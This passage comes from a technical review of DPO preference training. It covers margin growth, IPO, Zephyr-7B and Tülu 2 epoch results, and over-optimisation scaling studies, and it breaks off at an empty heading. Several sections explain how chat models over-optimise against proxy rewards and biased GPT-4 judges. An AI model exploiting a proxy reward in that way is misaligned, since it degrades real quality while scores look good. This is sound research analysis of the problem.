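| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
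| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by over a quarter. Of these six checkpoints, the one with the lowest validation loss had the highest error. But most of the improvement came before the training error reached zero, and the last 3,600 epochs lowered the validation error by only 0.2 percentage points.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, applied this theory to DPO. They assumed that the margins respond linearly to small changes in the model's weights, which turns DPO into logistic regression with one example per pair. If the pairs are separable, the overall change to the model then tends towards the maximum-margin direction, and a small set of support pairs determines that direction.

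To test this, they added up each pair's gradient weight during training on 1,000 pairs. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the top 10% of pairs held about 12% of the total after one epoch and 52% after three. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the share rose from 11% to 44%. The much smaller GPT-2 models took 1,000 epochs to reach 40–44%. Training for large models can therefore start to concentrate on a few difficult pairs within a run of normal length, at least on a dataset this small. Some of those pairs may be difficult because their labels are wrong.

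There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the analogy. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may not hold throughout a large model's training. *Position* (2026) cites an extension of the maximum-margin result to some deep networks, but the extension covers only networks whose output scales in a simple way with their weights, a condition chat models don't meet exactly. Developers also usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, and Soudry and colleagues found that Adam didn't converge to the maximum-margin direction even on a simple dataset. Finally, the direction settles so slowly that a DPO run too short to reach Azar and colleagues' limit is also too short to reach the maximum-margin direction.

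### Why held-out loss can rise while accuracy holds

The rise in validation loss on CIFAR-10 has a simple cause, and the same thing can happen with preference pairs. Suppose a model ranks 75 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, and every margin has the same size, positive for those 75 and negative for the other 25:

| Size of the margins | Loss on a correct pair | Loss on an incorrect pair | Mean loss | Accuracy |
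|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.974 | 0.599 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.563 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.627 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 1.257 | 75% |

Increasing the size of the margins from 1 to 5 lowers the loss by about 0.31 on each correctly ranked pair and raises it by about 3.69 on each incorrectly ranked one. The mean loss more than doubles and ends up well above the 0.693 of an untrained model, though the model still ranks the same pairs correctly.

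Accuracy can even improve while the loss rises. With 75 of 100 pairs correct and margins of 1, the mean loss is 0.563. With 80 correct and margins of 5, it is 1.007. At margins of 5, the model would need about 89% accuracy to bring the loss back down to 0.563.

For logistic regression, Soudry and colleagues prove that if the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss will eventually grow without limit. They advise developers to use the validation error instead of the validation loss to decide when to stop training.

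The loss here penalises overconfidence. A margin of 5 corresponds to a predicted win probability of 99.3%, but the chosen response ranks higher in only 75% of the pairs. This doesn't matter for a classifier if its users need only the predicted class. In DPO, however, the margins are computed from the chat model's own log-probabilities, so their size affects what it writes. In the formula for the best policy, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

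The analogy with logistic regression therefore addresses only part of Azar and colleagues' warning. It explains how a model can keep ranking held-out pairs well while the margins grow, but it doesn't show that the model stays close to the reference model, which is what their argument is about. If held-out loss rises while accuracy stays steady, that is a sign that the model is moving further from the reference, and separate tests are needed to find out whether its responses get worse as a result.

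### Losses with a finite target

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives every pair a finite target. They replaced the reward in the RLHF objective with the probability that a response beats another one drawn at random from the distribution behind the data. A probability can't exceed 1, so unanimous labels no longer imply an infinite reward. The resulting loss for a pair is

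$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as β does in DPO. With τ = 0.1, the target is a gap of 5. Before training, the gap is 0 and the loss is 25. The loss falls to zero at a gap of 5 and rises back to 25 at a gap of 10, so training pushes a model that overshoots back towards 5.

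With β = 0.1, a gap of 5 gives a margin of only 0.5, at which the DPO loss is still 0.474.

In the example with two answers and unanimous labels, the best IPO policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 99.3% with τ = 0.1, 62% with τ = 1 and 51% with τ = 10. τ now controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, as Azar and colleagues intended.

IPO also limits the damage from relying on a single label. If 80% of people prefer one response and the dataset includes all their labels, 80% of the targets are +5 and 20% are −5, so the average is +3. With only one label, the target is +5 or −5, which may be wrong, but only by a limited amount.

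Like DPO's loss, IPO's depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects to this because IPO doesn't keep the probability of each response close to its value under the reference model.

Another limitation is that IPO's ranking depends on which responses the labellers compare. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that even when one response beats every other in direct comparison, no fixed way of sampling responses guarantees that IPO ranks it highest. Suppose response A beats B and C 51% of the time each, while B beats C 99% of the time. If all three are sampled equally often, B has the highest average win rate, so IPO favours B. This can't happen if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which IPO does not assume.

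Label smoothing makes a smaller change to DPO. The developer assumes that some fraction of the labels are wrong, say 10%, and trains on a weighted mixture of the loss for the recorded label and the loss for the opposite one:

$$-0.9\log\sigma(m)-0.1\log\sigma(-m)$$

For a pair on which 90% of people agree, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 9, about 2.2, where it is 0.325. At a margin of 5, it is 0.507.

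With β = 0.1, a margin of 2.2 is a gap of 22 between the log-ratios, more than four times IPO's target at the same setting. Label smoothing also corrects an excessive margin more gently than IPO does, because the size of its gradient is capped, while IPO's grows with the distance from the target.

A third option is a hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, which Calandriello and colleagues compare with DPO and IPO. A pair adds nothing to this loss once its margin reaches 1, so the loss neither encourages nor penalises a larger margin.

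### Noisy labels and theoretical guarantees

Label smoothing applies the same error rate to every pair, although some comparisons are obvious and others are close to a coin toss. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticises DPO and similar methods for treating all labels as certain. If people split evenly between two responses, the Bradley–Terry model gives both the same reward, so the margin should be zero. With a single label for that pair, DPO still pushes the two rewards apart, and the target margin with label smoothing is still 2.2.

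Some disagreement reflects differences between people, not mistakes. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) add information about the labeller's group to the prompt and give more weight to groups on which the model has a high loss. This lets a model learn opposite preferences for different groups instead of treating the smaller group's labels as noise.

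Theorists have also studied what a low loss guarantees on unseen pairs. Wills and colleagues consider the average loss over the whole population of prompts, responses and labellers. They compare a model's loss $L$ and preference accuracy $P$ with the best possible values, $L^*$ and $P^*$, and show that

$$P^*-P\le\sqrt{2\,(L-L^*)}$$

A model whose loss is within 0.005 of the best possible is therefore within 10 percentage points of the best possible accuracy.

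The guarantee doesn't work in reverse, so a high loss doesn't imply low accuracy. Suppose 75% of people prefer one response in every pair, and a model ranks that response higher each time with a margin of 5. Its accuracy is the best possible, but its loss is 1.257, against a minimum of 0.562. At that loss, the bound allows an accuracy shortfall of 118 percentage points, which is meaningless.

The bound concerns the population loss, and a low training loss doesn't establish that the population loss is low. Wills and colleagues derive bounds for models trained on finite samples, but only for models whose scores they clip to a fixed range. Clipping rules out the unlimited growth that Azar and colleagues describe. The bounds also include a term for preferences that no set of scores can represent, such as cycles, and a larger model doesn't reduce this term.

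In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues change the training method instead. They train several models on separate parts of the data and combine them cautiously, favouring responses on which the models agree. In a simplified setting where each response has its own parameter, their guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy well, whereas DPO's guarantees require coverage of every policy, the demanding condition that Song and colleagues identified.

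Much of this theory measures success by how well a model ranks pairs. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024), for example, defines a model's risk as how often it misranks unseen pairs. Ranking pairs well doesn't show that the model's own responses have improved, as Wills and colleagues caution.

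## Zephyr-7B: perfect training accuracy and unharmed chat scores

Zephyr-7B is the best-known case in which developers measured both how well a DPO-trained model ranked its training pairs and how well it answered users' questions. Its ranking became perfect, and its chat scores still rose. But the experiment was small, and GPT-4 was the only judge of the answers.

### The training recipe

Tunstall and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face wanted to build a good chat model without human labels. They started from Mistral 7B, an open base model, and took their training data from other language models.

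For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the Zephyr team used UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They first trained on the whole collection, but the resulting model made capitalisation errors and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team then corrected the capitalisation, filtered out the unhelpful answers and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

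The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different models. GPT-4 rated every response on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the chosen one. The team picked the rejected one at random from the other three, rather than always taking the worst, to add variety and make the task harder. Ties aside, the rejected response is the second-best in about a third of the pairs, so many comparisons are close.

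The DPO run used a β of 0.1, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, that peaked at $5\times10^{-7}$. In *RLHF progress*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, co-author Lambert gives $3\times10^{-4}$ as the usual default in machine learning, which is 600 times higher. He suspects that the low rate was a large part of why DPO worked so well here. The chat scores may have survived three epochs partly because each update was so small.

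Most runs took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, so it was practical to try several combinations of SFT and DPO epochs and keep the best. The released model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO.

### Chat scores at each stage

| Training after Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of DPO, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| One epoch of SFT | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| One epoch of SFT, then SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
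| One epoch of SFT, then one of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| One epoch of SFT, then three of DPO (the released model) | 7.34 | 90.60% |

The first four rows come from an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one step at a time. The last row comes from the paper's main results table. The win rates are against AlpacaEval's older baseline.

The model without SFT had never learned the format of a conversation. In one example, it answered a riddle about a race correctly but then kept printing empty formatting markers.

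Extra SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses lowered both scores, while DPO on pairs from the same dataset raised both. The Olmo 3 developers saw the same contrast two years later with their reasoning model.

One epoch of DPO added 0.36 to the MT-Bench score but only 0.42 percentage points to the AlpacaEval win rate, which has a standard error of about 1.2. Tunstall and colleagues call this a large increase on both benchmarks, but their figures support that only for MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval win rate rose by 4.5 points between the one-epoch model and the released one, nearly three times the standard error of that difference if the two errors are independent. Taken at face value, almost all the benefit on AlpacaEval came after the point at which the team considered the model strongly overfitted.

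Comparing scores from two different tables is risky, because the evaluations may have differed in more than the number of epochs. The team tested the effect of epochs directly with a grid of MT-Bench scores for different numbers of SFT and DPO epochs. The best model in the grid also had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO.

### What happened on held-out pairs

The paper infers overfitting from training accuracy alone. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, the model card for the released model, has a fuller record, with training loss, held-out loss and held-out accuracy at every 100th step of the three-epoch run. Averaging the readings within each epoch gives this:

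| Epoch | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 81% |

In the first epoch the two losses are the same, as expected, because the model computes the loss on each training pair before training on it.

In the second epoch, training repeats the same pairs. Between steps 1,900 and 2,000, the training loss drops from 0.50 to 0.09, while the held-out loss barely changes, from 0.529 to 0.537. The model could not have learned much about preferences in general in a hundred steps at this learning rate, and if it had, the held-out loss would have fallen too. It had already fitted the individual pairs during the first epoch. The training loss drops again, from 0.13 to 0.02, at the start of the third epoch.

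The model did memorise its training data, including some incorrect labels. According to *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β*, a page that accompanies Hugging Face's training code, a team at the company Argilla later found a few thousand incorrect GPT-4 labels in the source dataset. Because the model ranks every training pair as labelled, it has learned any of those errors that ended up in its pairs.

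The held-out loss was lowest, at 0.4957, at step 400, about a fifth of the way through the first epoch and before the learning rate had finished its initial rise. Someone following the textbook rule would have kept that checkpoint and discarded the other 93% of the run. By the end, the held-out loss had risen to 0.752, worse than the 0.693 of a model with no preference training.

Held-out accuracy shows no such warning sign. It rose between the first and second epochs and then stayed about level, peaking at 87.5% and finishing at 78.1%. But these measurements are very coarse, since every accuracy in the log is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each may be based on only 64 pairs. If so, the fall from the peak to the final value is a difference of six pairs, and the improvement from the first epoch to the second is about three.

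Zephyr-7B overfit its preference pairs as measured by the loss, but its accuracy shows no clear sign of overfitting. Growing margins can explain the difference, as they did for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The average held-out margin rose from 1.4 at the end of the first epoch to 2.4 at the end of the second and 3.8 at the end of the third.

The optimiser probably explains the growth in the third epoch, when the training pairs had little influence on the gradient. A pair's weight in the gradient is never larger than its loss, so the average weight in that epoch was at most about 0.012, against 0.5 at the start. But Adam rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so even small gradients can keep changing the model's parameters. The held-out loss levelled off at about 0.75 over the last few hundred steps, but the learning rate was falling to zero by then, so this doesn't mean that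 further training would have been harmless.

### The exception: more than one epoch of SFT

The same paper reports that longer DPO training did lower the scores when the SFT model had been trained for more than one epoch.

Tunstall and colleagues don't explain this. It resembles the result in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, where overtrained SFT models gained less from the reinforcement learning that followed. Perhaps a model trained for several epochs on one set of answers has less room to improve on another, but the Zephyr team didn't test that.

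*Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β* mentions a bug in the SFT software's learning-rate schedule that ended training early, so the one, two and three epochs of SFT in the grid may not have been full epochs.

Even so, a developer with a different SFT model can't assume that three epochs will be safe. The exception used the same pairs and DPO settings as Zephyr, and the outcome depended on the model that DPO started from.

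### Noise and the choice of the best run

In Interconnects, Lambert wrote that people often regard MT-Bench differences of this size as noise, and that it wasn't clear whether longer DPO or SFT training had really changed the model. He added that research labs commonly go quickly with the highest score.

That habit inflates the winning score. If nine runs are equally good and chance moves each MT-Bench score with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring one will land about 0.15 above the average by luck alone. If this noise makes the gains from extra DPO epochs too small to trust, the same may be true of the exception, the losses after extra SFT.

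The judge is another source of variation. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) re-evaluated the released Zephyr model in *Camels in a Changing Climate* and got an AlpacaEval win rate of 86.3%, compared with 90.60% in Zephyr's own paper. The most likely reason is that AlpacaEval did not specify a version of GPT-4 as the judge, while Ivison and colleagues used the same one throughout. The 4.3-point difference is almost as large as the apparent gain from two extra epochs of DPO. The two evaluations nearly agree on MT-Bench, at 7.35 and 7.34.

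These doubts weaken the claim that three epochs are better than one much more than the claim that three epochs did no serious harm. The final model scored 0.7 points higher on MT-Bench than the SFT model it started from, equivalent to one extra point on 112 of the 160 answers. If memorising the pairs had ruined the model's answers, even a noisy benchmark would probably have shown it, though a small decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

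### GPT-4 as both labeller and judge

A more serious weakness is that GPT-4 both rated the responses in UltraFeedback and judged the two chat benchmarks. If GPT-4 rates bulleted lists more highly than people do, the preference pairs would train the model to write more lists, and those lists would raise its benchmark scores. This would be over-optimisation that neither benchmark could detect.

Interconnects describes the overlap as a form of contamination that is hard to measure. Tunstall and colleagues name the use of GPT-4 as an evaluator as the study's main limitation, because it tends to favour models trained on its own outputs and long answers that may be wrong. They ran no human evaluation, and GPT-4's general agreement with human judges offers little reassurance because that agreement is weakest for closely matched models such as these. Lambert's remark that Zephyr's users seemed happy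 is almost the only human evidence he offers, and it doesn't show whether training for three epochs was better or worse than training for one.

A convincing test would have people compare answers from the one-epoch and three-epoch models without knowing which was which. A cheaper option is to use a judge model from a different developer, though it might share some of GPT-4's biases.

### Whether the repetition itself helped

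Even if the three-epoch model really was better, repeating the pairs may not be the reason. Training for three epochs makes three times as many updates as training for one, so the model also has more opportunity to move away from the reference model. To separate the effect of repetition from that of extra updates, the team would have needed a comparison run with the same number of updates on three times as many different pairs.

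Hugging Face's later experience suggests that the repetition was unnecessary. *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β* explains that, once the team had accounted for the wrong labels and the SFT bug, one epoch with β = 0.01 performed comparably to the released model, which used three epochs with β = 0.1. When β is ten times smaller, the log-ratios have to be ten times further apart to produce the same margin, so each pair keeps influencing the model for longer. One pass at the lower β might therefore change the model about as much as three passes did before. This is only a plausible explanation, because three things changed at once.

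Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* is a one-epoch model from the same replication. It finished with a much better held-out loss than the original (0.547 versus 0.752) but slightly worse held-out accuracy (74.2% versus 78.1%). The runs aren't directly comparable, because the replication used a learning rate ten times higher and QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights on top of a compressed model.

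### Tülu 2: the same recipe on a larger model

Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI soon applied Zephyr's recipe to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the largest ten times Zephyr's size. They ran SFT on about 326,000 examples, then trained for three epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings. They were surprised that the settings worked at every size.

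In Interconnects, Lambert gives AlpacaEval results by epoch for the largest model, Tülu 2 70B. The win rate rose 5 points in the first epoch, 4 in the second and marginally in the third. These figures are rounded, since Ivison and colleagues report a total increase of 8.5 points, from 86.6% to 95.1%. Lambert says training looked very similar to Zephyr's, and that the team chose the third epoch mostly on instinct. They had only one such run, which took about seven days.

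Tülu 2 makes it less likely that Zephyr's result was a fluke of one small model, at least for the second epoch. The 4-point gain from that epoch is several times the standard error, which is about 0.7 points at win rates this high. The gain from the third epoch could be chance.

But GPT-4 again both labelled the pairs and judged the answers, and scores on the benchmark were by then close to the maximum. In Ivison and colleagues' evaluation, Tülu 2 70B beat the baseline more often than GPT-4 did (95.1% against 91.2%), though it scored well below GPT-4 on MT-Bench (7.89 against 9.18). A win rate that ranks Tülu above GPT-4 probably no longer tracks overall quality, so a further one-point gain means little.

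The two benchmarks also disagree about the smallest model:

| Model | MT-Bench before DPO | MT-Bench after | AlpacaEval before DPO | AlpacaEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 6.30 | 6.27 | 73.9% | 85.1% |
| Tülu 2 13B | 6.70 | 7.00 | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| Tülu 2 70B | 7.49 | 7.89 | 86.6% | 95.1% |

Three epochs of DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate by 11 points but did not raise its MT-Bench score. Whether DPO improved the model's chat quality therefore depends on the benchmark, even though both benchmarks use the same judge. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect longer answers, which all three models gave after DPO.

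### The precedent with human raters

InstructGPT's SFT models also improved after their validation loss had started to rise, and in that case people judged the answers. GPT-4's preferences as a judge therefore need not explain Zephyr's scores.

InstructGPT is only a partial precedent for Zephyr, because the two losses rise for different reasons. SFT loss rises through changes of wording that people have no reason to mind. DPO loss rises because the model becomes overconfident in how it ranks pairs, and people might mind the other changes in the model that come with this. The InstructGPT result makes Zephyr's more believable, but it can't replace a human evaluation of a DPO model after each epoch.

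### Later comparisons of epochs

Several later studies tracked DPO models over more than one epoch. In most, performance levelled off after a few epochs, but in the study closest to Zephyr's setting, performance on held-out pairs declined in the second epoch.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares one epoch of training on UltraFeedback with two, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. With standard DPO, held-out accuracy fell from 71.15% after one epoch to 68.36% after two. The score on RewardBench, a separate collection of preference pairs for testing reward models, fell from 75.46 to 73.33. This is overfitting in the strict sense, and it conflicts with Zephyr's log, where accuracy rose in the second epoch. The log's accuracies may be based on as few as 64 pairs, so the newer result deserves more weight, although it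 comes from a smaller model.

It is less clear whether the answers also got worse. Chittepu and colleagues give no win rates by epoch for standard DPO, and those for their modified versions are mixed. Their main experiments do show that a model can be more accurate at ranking held-out pairs but worse at generating responses. They designed a version of DPO that demands a larger margin on pairs where the preference is stronger, and they chose its training comparisons in two ways. One represented every pair equally, and the resulting model's held-out accuracy was about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline. The other used strong preferences more often, and the resulting model was less accurate on held-out pairs but better for generating responses. The more accurate model had improved on close calls but got worse on the clear-cut pairs, which apparently matter more for what a model writes.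 A 3-point fall in held-out accuracy therefore doesn't imply worse chat.

In a much longer run, test accuracy levelled off after the second epoch. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with DPO for five epochs to predict people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, using β = 0.1 and about 21,000 examples. In one of its two conditions, test accuracy was 36.5% before training and 46.6%, 54.4%, 55.8%, 55.4% and 55.8% after successive epochs. In the other, it was 49.5% after the second epoch and 50.5% after the fifth. The researchers split the data by question before making extra copies of the comparisons, so no test question appeared in training.

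Like Zephyr's log, *LLMAdBench* thus shows that repeated passes need not damage performance on unseen comparisons. However, it measures how well the model predicts preferences about adverts, and a chat model's ordinary answers could change without affecting that result.

Performance plateaued even later in forecasting. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used DPO to train two 14-billion-parameter models on their own forecasts, ranked using real outcomes. Accuracy levelled off at the fifth epoch for Phi-4 and at the fourth for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The learning rate was 100 times Zephyr's, though training updated only a small set of added weights. It helped that these pairs, unlike UltraFeedback's, were on-policy and labelled from real outcomes instead of a judge's preferences, so repeated passes had less bias to reinforce.

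*THaLLE* (2024), a report on financial exams from the Thai company KBTG, suggests that DPO might resist overfitting better than SFT, and attributes this to the reference model holding the trained model back. But DPO also improved the scores much less. On a mock exam from 2020, the Qwen2 7B model answered 57.4% of the questions correctly before training, 58.9% after DPO and 66.8% after SFT. DPO may have overfitted more slowly just because the model was learning more slowly.

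Developers of general chat models have largely returned to one epoch of DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which compares preference datasets across eight open models, used one epoch for seven of them and two for SmolLM2-1.7B. Olmo 3 also used one epoch. These choices aren't evidence that a second or third epoch does harm, because one epoch takes less compute and, as Hugging Face found with Zephyr, a lower β may bring the same benefit as extra epochs.

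## When further training lowers chat quality

Zephyr's chat scores rose over three epochs of DPO. In a 2024 study of the smaller Pythia models, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch and then fell. Both teams used the same peak learning rate, and the Pythia runs made about an eighth as many updates, so heavier training does not explain the fall. The Pythia study measured it using a method from earlier research on RLHF.

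### Over-optimisation in RLHF

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels for 90,000 pairs, then trained a chat model against a proxy. Most runs had no KL penalty, so the reward did not penalise the chat model for moving away from its starting point.

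For reinforcement learning, a short formula fitted the rise and fall of the gold score well:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The constant $a$ governs the early gain, and $b$ governs how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The slope of the curve is $a-b-b\ln d$, which is zero at

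$$d=e^{a/b-1}$$

With the illustrative values $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the peak is at $d=e\approx2.7$:

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.00 |

The gain stays within 10% of its peak between a KL of 4 and a KL of 16, so the best checkpoint would be hard to identify with a noisy benchmark. A developer who stopped at a KL of 4 would have seen only improvement, which would not reliably predict the effect of another epoch.

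Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to their data rather than deriving it from a theory. They chose it after trying several others, and they warn that it probably fails close to the starting point, where it makes the curve infinitely steep. The KL values also don't carry over between methods. When they generated many responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, instead of using reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked at a much smaller KL. A KL that did damage in their experiment might therefore be harmless in DPO, or the reverse.

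Larger proxy reward models delayed the fall. As the proxy grew, $b$ shrank while $a$ stayed about the same. Reducing $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example above moves the peak from a KL of 7 to 20 and raises the peak gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data for the proxy also helped, but a larger chat model did not. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter model peaked at almost the same KL as that of a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

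Adding a KL penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given KL. It only made the run settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping early would have, though the researchers suspect that this result is sensitive to their settings.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the chat model starts to write responses unlike those the proxy learned from, which the proxy scores unreliably. Ordinary noise in the reward model can't account for the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, training against the proxy would raise the gold score less than the proxy's score, but the gold score would keep rising.

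### The same pattern without a reward model

In DPO, there is no separate reward model for the chat model to exploit, and the model doesn't generate responses during training. It was unclear whether the same rise and fall would occur. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it did. (Rafailov had also led the work that introduced DPO.)

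They compared three losses: DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which uses the hinge loss. With each loss, they trained Pythia models (open models for research) of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, giving 63 combinations. The task was summarising Reddit posts. Every model went through SFT on this task, then trained for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs.

To measure quality, the researchers had each model summarise 256 held-out posts. GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the human-written one for the same post, with the two shown in random order.

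For all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. Lowering β let the models move further from the reference model, so a developer who chose a small β to get a large change from the SFT model could end up with worse summaries than one who chose a larger β.

The same thing happened within single runs. With the loosest constraint, the win rate peaked after 25% of the epoch, then fell while the KL divergence kept rising. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates, or 23,000 pairs. The learning rate warmed up over the first 150 updates, so the win rate peaked only about 30 updates after the learning rate reached its full value.

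The researchers scored only a few checkpoints in each run, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later than 25%. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a drop of that size between two checkpoints could be chance. The pattern is more convincing than any one curve because it recurs across losses, model sizes and values of β.

At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model than the larger models did from theirs, wrote worse summaries and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to over-optimisation.

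In DPO, one network serves as both the chat model and the reward model, so a larger chat model comes with a better implicit reward. This may be why size helped here. Gao and colleagues found that a larger chat model peaked at the same KL as a smaller one, but their reward model was a separate network, and enlarging that network did help.

IPO kept the models closer to the reference model at the same β, and the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with it. Rafailov and colleagues take this as support for Azar and colleagues' argument that DPO's loss doesn't properly enforce the KL constraint. But IPO gives every pair a finite target margin, so a smaller KL at the same β would be expected anyway. These results don't show that an IPO model writes better summaries than a DPO model at an equal distance from the reference, and a developer might get a similar benefit from DPO with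 a larger β or a shorter run.

The formula from RLHF also fitted the DPO results, with the win rate in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls, but they don't favour this formula. It can't hold at large distances, because it falls without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

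To check whether the effect was limited to Pythia or summarisation, the researchers also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. DPO and SLiC again over-optimised across values of β.

### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

In the Pythia runs, summaries got worse during the first epoch, when every training pair was still new to the model, so training on repeated examples can't have caused the decline.

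If the same Reddit posts or summaries recur across pairs, the Pythia models could have memorised a little within one epoch, as InstructGPT's reward model did. But if memorisation were the main cause, accuracy on held-out pairs should have fallen along with the win rate, and the two were almost unrelated.

Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the target is the score on a finite sample. More data of the same kind fixes that problem, but it may not fix the mismatch in the Pythia runs between how well the models ranked summaries and how well they wrote them.

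Repeated passes over the same data may not be particularly harmful. In a check on their reward models, Gao and colleagues trained for four epochs instead of one and saw no change in the gold score. Training for one epoch on four times as much data gave a substantially better result.

Developers using RLHF can therefore train the reward model on more pairs without training the chat model for longer. In DPO, each additional pair also moves the chat model further from the reference model. This may be why the Olmo 3 developers had to limit the number of pairs even in a single epoch.

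Never using the same pair twice would therefore not have protected the Pythia models. A second epoch matters because it makes the run longer, not because it repeats the pairs.

### Loss and accuracy did not track quality

The metrics that training software already reports may not warn a developer if quality falls during the first pass. Rafailov and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's preference accuracy and loss against its win rate. For DPO and SLiC, they found little or no relationship between accuracy and win rate. For IPO, they found a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. It disappeared among IPO models of the same size. Loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

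Both measures were computed on held-out examples, so the problem isn't just that training figures overstate a model's quality. Checking unseen pairs, the usual remedy, did not help. In pre-training, by contrast, a lower loss is a fairly dependable sign of a better model.

An accuracy of 65% measured on 256 pairs has a standard error of about 3 points. If the true accuracies of same-sized models differed by only a few points, noise could have hidden a modest relationship between accuracy and quality. The study shows that accuracy is too imprecise at this sample size to identify the best checkpoint, but it is weaker evidence that accuracy and quality are unrelated.

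The loss may also be a misleading way to compare models trained with different values of β. Because β scales the margin, two such models can have the same loss even though one has moved much further from its reference model.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compares two settings for training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback for six epochs, with four random seeds each. One setting used β = 0.01 and the other used β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. From the end of the first epoch onwards, their average validation losses never differed by more than 0.005. However, the KL divergence was about three to four times larger with the smaller β.

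Halving β should increase the KL divergence by a factor of about four. The gap between log-ratios must be twice as large to give the same margin, and for modest changes the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance from the reference model. A developer could not see this increase by comparing the two loss curves.

That experiment is about distance rather than chat quality. But quality depended heavily on distance in the Pythia runs, so a measure that can't distinguish a KL of 5 from a KL of 20 is unlikely to find the point where quality peaks.

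Barla and colleagues found a similar mismatch on general chat in 2026, with newer models. The DPO checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses tended to go with better win rates. In their runs, stopping at the lowest loss would have ended training too early. That fits Zephyr, whose held-out loss reached its minimum a fifth of the way through the first epoch.

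### Comparison with Zephyr

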